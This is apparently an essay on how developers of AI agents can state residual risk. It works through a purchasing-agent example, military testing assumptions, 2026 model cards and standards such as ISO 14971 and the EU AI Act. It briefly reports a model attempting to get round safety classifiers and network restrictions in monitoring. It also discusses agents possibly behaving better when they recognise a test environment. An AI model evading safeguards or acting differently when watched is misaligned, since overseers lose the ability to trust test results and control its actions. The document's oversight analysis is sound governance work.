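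| Runs | 3,000 runs in a mock office, each of a different scenario. A program compared every payment with the approvals, and a person read 300 trajectories |
| Bound | No unauthorised payments. At 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of tasks like these end in one, or up to 200 a month at 200,000 tasks |
| Known differences from use | Scripted suppliers, an empty memory at the start of each run, no task longer than 50 steps |
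| Not tested | Refunds, forged invoices from a real supplier's mailbox, the 15 sets of three tools that include supplier chat and could leak data, and over 99.9% of possible five-call sequences |
| Assumptions | Real tasks resemble the scenarios, and the agent did not behave better because it recognised the mock office |
| Limits on harm | The payment service automatically releases payments of up to £500, and no more than £1 million a day in total. A person at the customer has to release anything beyond that |
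| Accepted by | The customer's finance director, by name |
| What would reverse the decision | Three unauthorised payments in a month, or evidence that an assumption is false |
| Expiry | After three months, or as soon as the model, scaffold, tools or permissions change |

If the developer names the configuration it tested, customers can check that they are running the same agent. If it also gives the number and kind of runs instead of calling the testing "extensive", they can check the arithmetic. The kind matters because repeated runs of a few scenarios would support a much weaker bound.

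The bound replaces "found no unauthorised payments", which readers could easily take to mean "there will be none". The finance director probably can't tell whether 0.1% is a lot, but she will know how 200 wrong payments a month would affect her department.

If each payment is limited to £500, 200 unauthorised payments a month would cost up to £100,000. If the customer compares payments with approvals every evening and stops the agent when they don't match, the loss on an average day at the same rate would be about seven payments, or some £3,300. These figures depend on the test, but the daily limit of £1 million holds even if every assumption about the agent is wrong. The agent could split a large invoice to stay under the limit per payment, so the service should also add up payments to the same supplier.

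Known differences and untested matters need separate entries because the reader can respond to them differently. Scripted suppliers might have made the agent look safer or less safe than it is, so the customer should treat the measured rate with some caution. There is no evidence about refunds, but the customer can forbid them. It can also switch off supplier chat, which would remove all 15 untested sets of tools. An entry that said only "some tool combinations remain untested" would be true but would not identify which tool to switch off.

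The assumptions show what the bound depends on, and the chance that one of them is wrong can easily outweigh the measured risk.

The finance director accepts the risk because her company would bear the loss, and the developer can't accept it on her behalf. She also needs the power to stop the agent, because without it, accepting the risk only determines who gets blamed.

Before the release, she should choose the condition for reversing the decision, while nobody has a reason to explain a failure away. She can set the limit at three unauthorised payments even though the test couldn't rule out 200, because accepting that uncertainty doesn't commit her to tolerating the payments if they happen. If the customer detects every unauthorised payment, this limit would stop an agent that makes one per 10,000 tasks after an average of four or five days. An agent that makes one per million tasks would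 reach the limit in about one month in 1,000.

### Why the statement needs an owner and an expiry date

Military planners face the same decision with much more at stake. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which is to use AI agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and it promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how much confidence current tests can justify for such systems. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. Several overlap with those that Mirto and colleagues list, and all eight apply to a purchasing agent:

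| Assumption | How the purchasing agent might strain it |
| --- | --- |
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and test an example of each | Two payments look alike, but one follows a fraudulent change of bank details |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which web pages to read |
| The set of connected tools and services is fixed | The customer adds a calendar |
| Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | A different first search leads to a different supplier, price and contract |
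| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory fills up while its version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | Finding the lowest price gradually displaces using approved suppliers |
| The behaviour of the parts predicts that of the whole | The ordering and payment workers each do their job but assume different quantities |
| A person can supervise the system | The budget holder gets 300 requests a day and approves them all |

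The assumption that evidence stays valid matters most for the expiry date. Richard and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical system that maintains a picture of ships at sea for successive watch officers. The system passes on its inferences and observations without marking which is which. The stored inferences influence what it does next, and testers never saw them. But nobody has changed the software, so no rule requires a new test, and the records list the system as unchanged while the evidence goes out of date.

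Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. They think the methods could support narrower claims if they mature, for example that the agent works within a defined role, that a checker compares its most consequential actions with explicit rules before they take effect, or that testers know how much its behaviour varies between runs. The purchasing agent's statement is similarly narrow, since it covers office goods for one customer and relies on a payment limit that doesn't need the agent's cooperation.

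They consider human supervision the largest remaining gap, but leave it out of their assessment of methods because it needs studies of people, which their review did not cover. The purchasing agent's statement relies on such supervision when it requires a person to release large payments, which is a safeguard only if that person sometimes refuses. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why. If the person approves all 500 payments in a month, the customer can't tell whether the agent made no mistakes or the person stopped checking. Planting a few wrong payments in the queue would show whether the person catches them.

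For uncertainty that no test can remove, Richard and colleagues propose naming an owner and defining the conditions under which the evidence expires. They describe this only briefly and consider it an open question how large a change should trigger a new test. At least three kinds of condition apply to the purchasing agent. The risk statement can expire on a set date, to account for slow changes that nobody notices. A declared change, such as a new tool, can invalidate it immediately. A change in the agent's behaviour should also invalidate it, even if nobody has touched the configuration.

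One method Richard and colleagues describe for detecting changes in behaviour is to keep a frozen copy of the certified system for comparison and replay a sample of real inputs on it. The purchasing agent's developer could give the same few hundred requests to the working agent and the frozen copy, with payments disabled. That would probably reveal a large rise in skipped approvals but not a change in unauthorised payments, so the calendar date is still necessary.

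The statement should name an owner for each limit as well as for the overall risk, because responsibility is otherwise easy to pass on. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) points out that developers, the organisations using an agent, cloud providers and open-source projects share responsibility for managing its risks, and that none of them can make an agent safe alone. If a change at the payment service removes the £500 limit, the developer, the customer and the service may each assume that one of the others has noticed.

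The study supports having expiry conditions more strongly than it supports any particular interval. Richard and colleagues ran no tests on agents. They inferred most of the problems from how agents and test methods work, and used public sources, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO. Many of the methods they discuss come from preprints and have not been validated for military use.

### Published statements in 2026

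The Opus 5 card does better on the items in the strong statement than its two-word rating suggests. Anthropic tested the final version with its safeguards except where the card notes otherwise, as it does for the tests of AI research ability, which used an earlier version. The card also discloses that Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic held no expert sessions to draw out dangerous abilities and ran no trials of how much the model helps people, because it considered Opus 5 no more dangerous in this area than Mythos 5.

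Reporting the number of runs is especially useful when it is small. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 in biology includes an exercise in which a model plans a 24-hour protein-design campaign. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 ran twice, delivering 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other. A model that succeeds in half of its runs would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that Opus 5 lacks the ability. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run the exercise at scale.

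Other judgements are harder to check. Opus 5 beats the highest human thresholds on all but two of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so the company no longer treats those tasks as evidence that the model falls short of its threshold for automating AI research. It relies mostly on its staff's experience of working with the model. The blogger thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic is now "going on vibes". Experience in daily work is evidence, and perhaps better evidence than a test that every new model passes, but outsiders cannot repeat it.

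According to the card's summary, Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also found that Opus 5 tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). If the purchasing agent needs 20 completions per task and behaves this way at just under that rate, it will make nearly 400 such attempts a month. Anthropic's staff use the model for different work, so the customer's rate could well be higher or lower. The calculation mainly shows why a small percentage should be stated alongside the expected number of completions.

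Anthropic's misalignment rating depends on comparisons with earlier models. It rates the risk from Opus 5 as no higher than before because the model seems neither more capable nor worse aligned than Fable 5. The rating for Fable 5, in turn, updates an earlier one for Mythos Preview. Building on earlier ratings saves work, but an error in the first rating carries over to every later model.

The passage that gives the rating does not identify who accepts the risk or give a date when the rating expires. Anthropic does renew its assessments, and in an earlier Risk Report it expected to publish a new one every three to six months. That schedule isn't an expiry date, because the old rating stays in place if the next report is late.

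In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. This shows how the model behaves by itself, but a customer would also need to know how often the product fails with those safeguards in place. The announcement says that alignment tests now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and that this testing "still has limits", which is true of any test. The August Risk Report is more useful here because it lists specific ways in which Anthropic's assessment could be wrong, for example that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

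Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework, and that it had paused internal work that did not meet stronger controls. In September, OpenAI classified the model as critical. The earlier wording, "cannot rule out", correctly indicates that evidence was missing, and OpenAI acted as if the model might have reached that level. But the wording is incomplete as a statement of residual risk. It is consistent with a probability of 1% or 90%, and it describes what the model might be able to do but leaves out the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

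METR and AISI did best on the items about measurement because their reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra state the main weaknesses next to the figures. They can't fill in the items on acceptance and expiry because they don't decide whether to release the model.

When developers cite outside evaluators to support their own ratings, readers should check which ratings the evaluators' findings support. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic reports that external testing was consistent with its judgement of the model's AI research ability. That agreement doesn't cover the separate rating of misalignment risk.

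### What standards and laws ask

Developers publish most of these statements voluntarily. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that only a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn such practices into legal requirements. Four texts show what a formal duty to state residual risk can look like:

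| Text | Who it is for | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 14971 (2019 edition) | Makers of medical devices | International standard that many regulators recognise |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Voluntary US guidance |
| Article 9 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software | Law, applying from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products |
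| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), safety and security chapter | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act |

Article 9 now applies from later dates than the original Act set. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that postponed the high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026.

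None of these texts sets a general limit on acceptable risk. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets its own criteria in advance and then judges each residual risk and the overall residual risk against them. Article 9 likewise requires the provider to judge both acceptable. It also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds the provider has defined beforehand. These thresholds are close to the bound in the strong statement, but the Act doesn't specify a confidence level, so either 300 or 3,000 clean runs could support the claim that an agent met its threshold.

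Three of the texts deal explicitly with risks that nobody can measure. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set criteria for accepting risks whose probability they can't estimate, and to list the possible consequences. For the purchasing agent, that would mean writing down what a leaked contract could cost, even without knowing how likely a leak is. NIST asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. The EU code calls for a safety margin in developers' risk limits, in case tests miss some of what the model can do or people get round the safeguards.

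ISO 14971 and the EU code have the strongest rules on who is responsible for a decision to accept risk and when that decision expires. ISO 14971 requires a medical device maker to assign the final review to people with the appropriate authority, and to reconsider its decision if experience with the device shows that a risk is no longer acceptable. The EU code requires a developer that signs it to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and generally to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. NIST makes an organisation's executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, and Article 9 requires regular review throughout a system's life.

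The texts differ most in who can read the result. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to tell users about significant residual risks, and NIST asks for documentation of the risks to buyers and end users. Under the EU code, developers send the full report to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The purchasing agent probably falls outside all the binding rules. Buying office goods isn't among the high-risk uses in the EU Act, and the code covers the company that made the underlying model, not the developer that built an agent on it. The customer can still write the ten items into its contract, which may be the quickest route because it doesn't depend on a law that starts in 2027.

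### Objections to detailed statements

Detailed disclosure tends to turn into boilerplate. Lawyers add warnings, nobody removes them, and users stop reading. The Opus 5 card is already more than 190 pages long. A developer can slow this down by deleting any line that could appear unchanged in the statement for a different product. "Performance may vary in real-world use" would go, and "no run was longer than 50 steps" would stay. The developer can also attach a decision to each untested item: test it before release, block it, or have the owner accept the risk. Customers then have a reason to read the list, because each line affects what they can do with the agent.

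A figure such as 0.1% can also give a false impression of precision, and busy readers sometimes remember the number and forget the assumptions. Replacing it with "low" removes information and leaves readers just as overconfident. The developer can put the figure and its main weakness in the same sentence, for example "at most 200 a month, if real invoices resemble our test invoices, which included no forgeries from a real supplier's mailbox". It should also leave the unmeasured part without a number. Admitting that nobody knows whether the agent recognised the mock office would be better than inventing a 2% chance that it did, since readers would probably multiply that number by the measured figures.

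The most serious objection is that developers have reasons to understate the risk. They want to sell the agent, they choose the tests, and they know which results look bad. Anthropic changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low", which shows that a developer will sometimes publish a worse rating, although the incidents behind the change were already public. A fuller statement doesn't remove the incentive to understate risk, and a dishonest developer could fill in all ten items misleadingly. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, argues that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability, and that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

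Specific statements make it riskier for a developer to understate residual risk, because others can catch it. If the developer registers its planned runs and measures before testing, as Williams and colleagues did with their forecasts, it can't quietly drop a bad result. An outside evaluator can rerun a sample of the scenarios, provided the developer can't block publication of the findings. The customer can compare the claimed bound with its own payment records.

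A contract can also make a developer pay for understating the risk. Suppose the developer claims that the agent makes at most two unauthorised payments a month and promises to repay any beyond that. If the agent actually makes 200 a month, each of up to £500, the developer will owe up to £99,000 a month for the other 198. A developer that believes its figure would expect to pay little under this promise, so a refusal suggests that it doubts the figure. The promise works only for losses that somebody detects and money can repair, so it would do little for a supplier whose confidential prices the agent had leaked.
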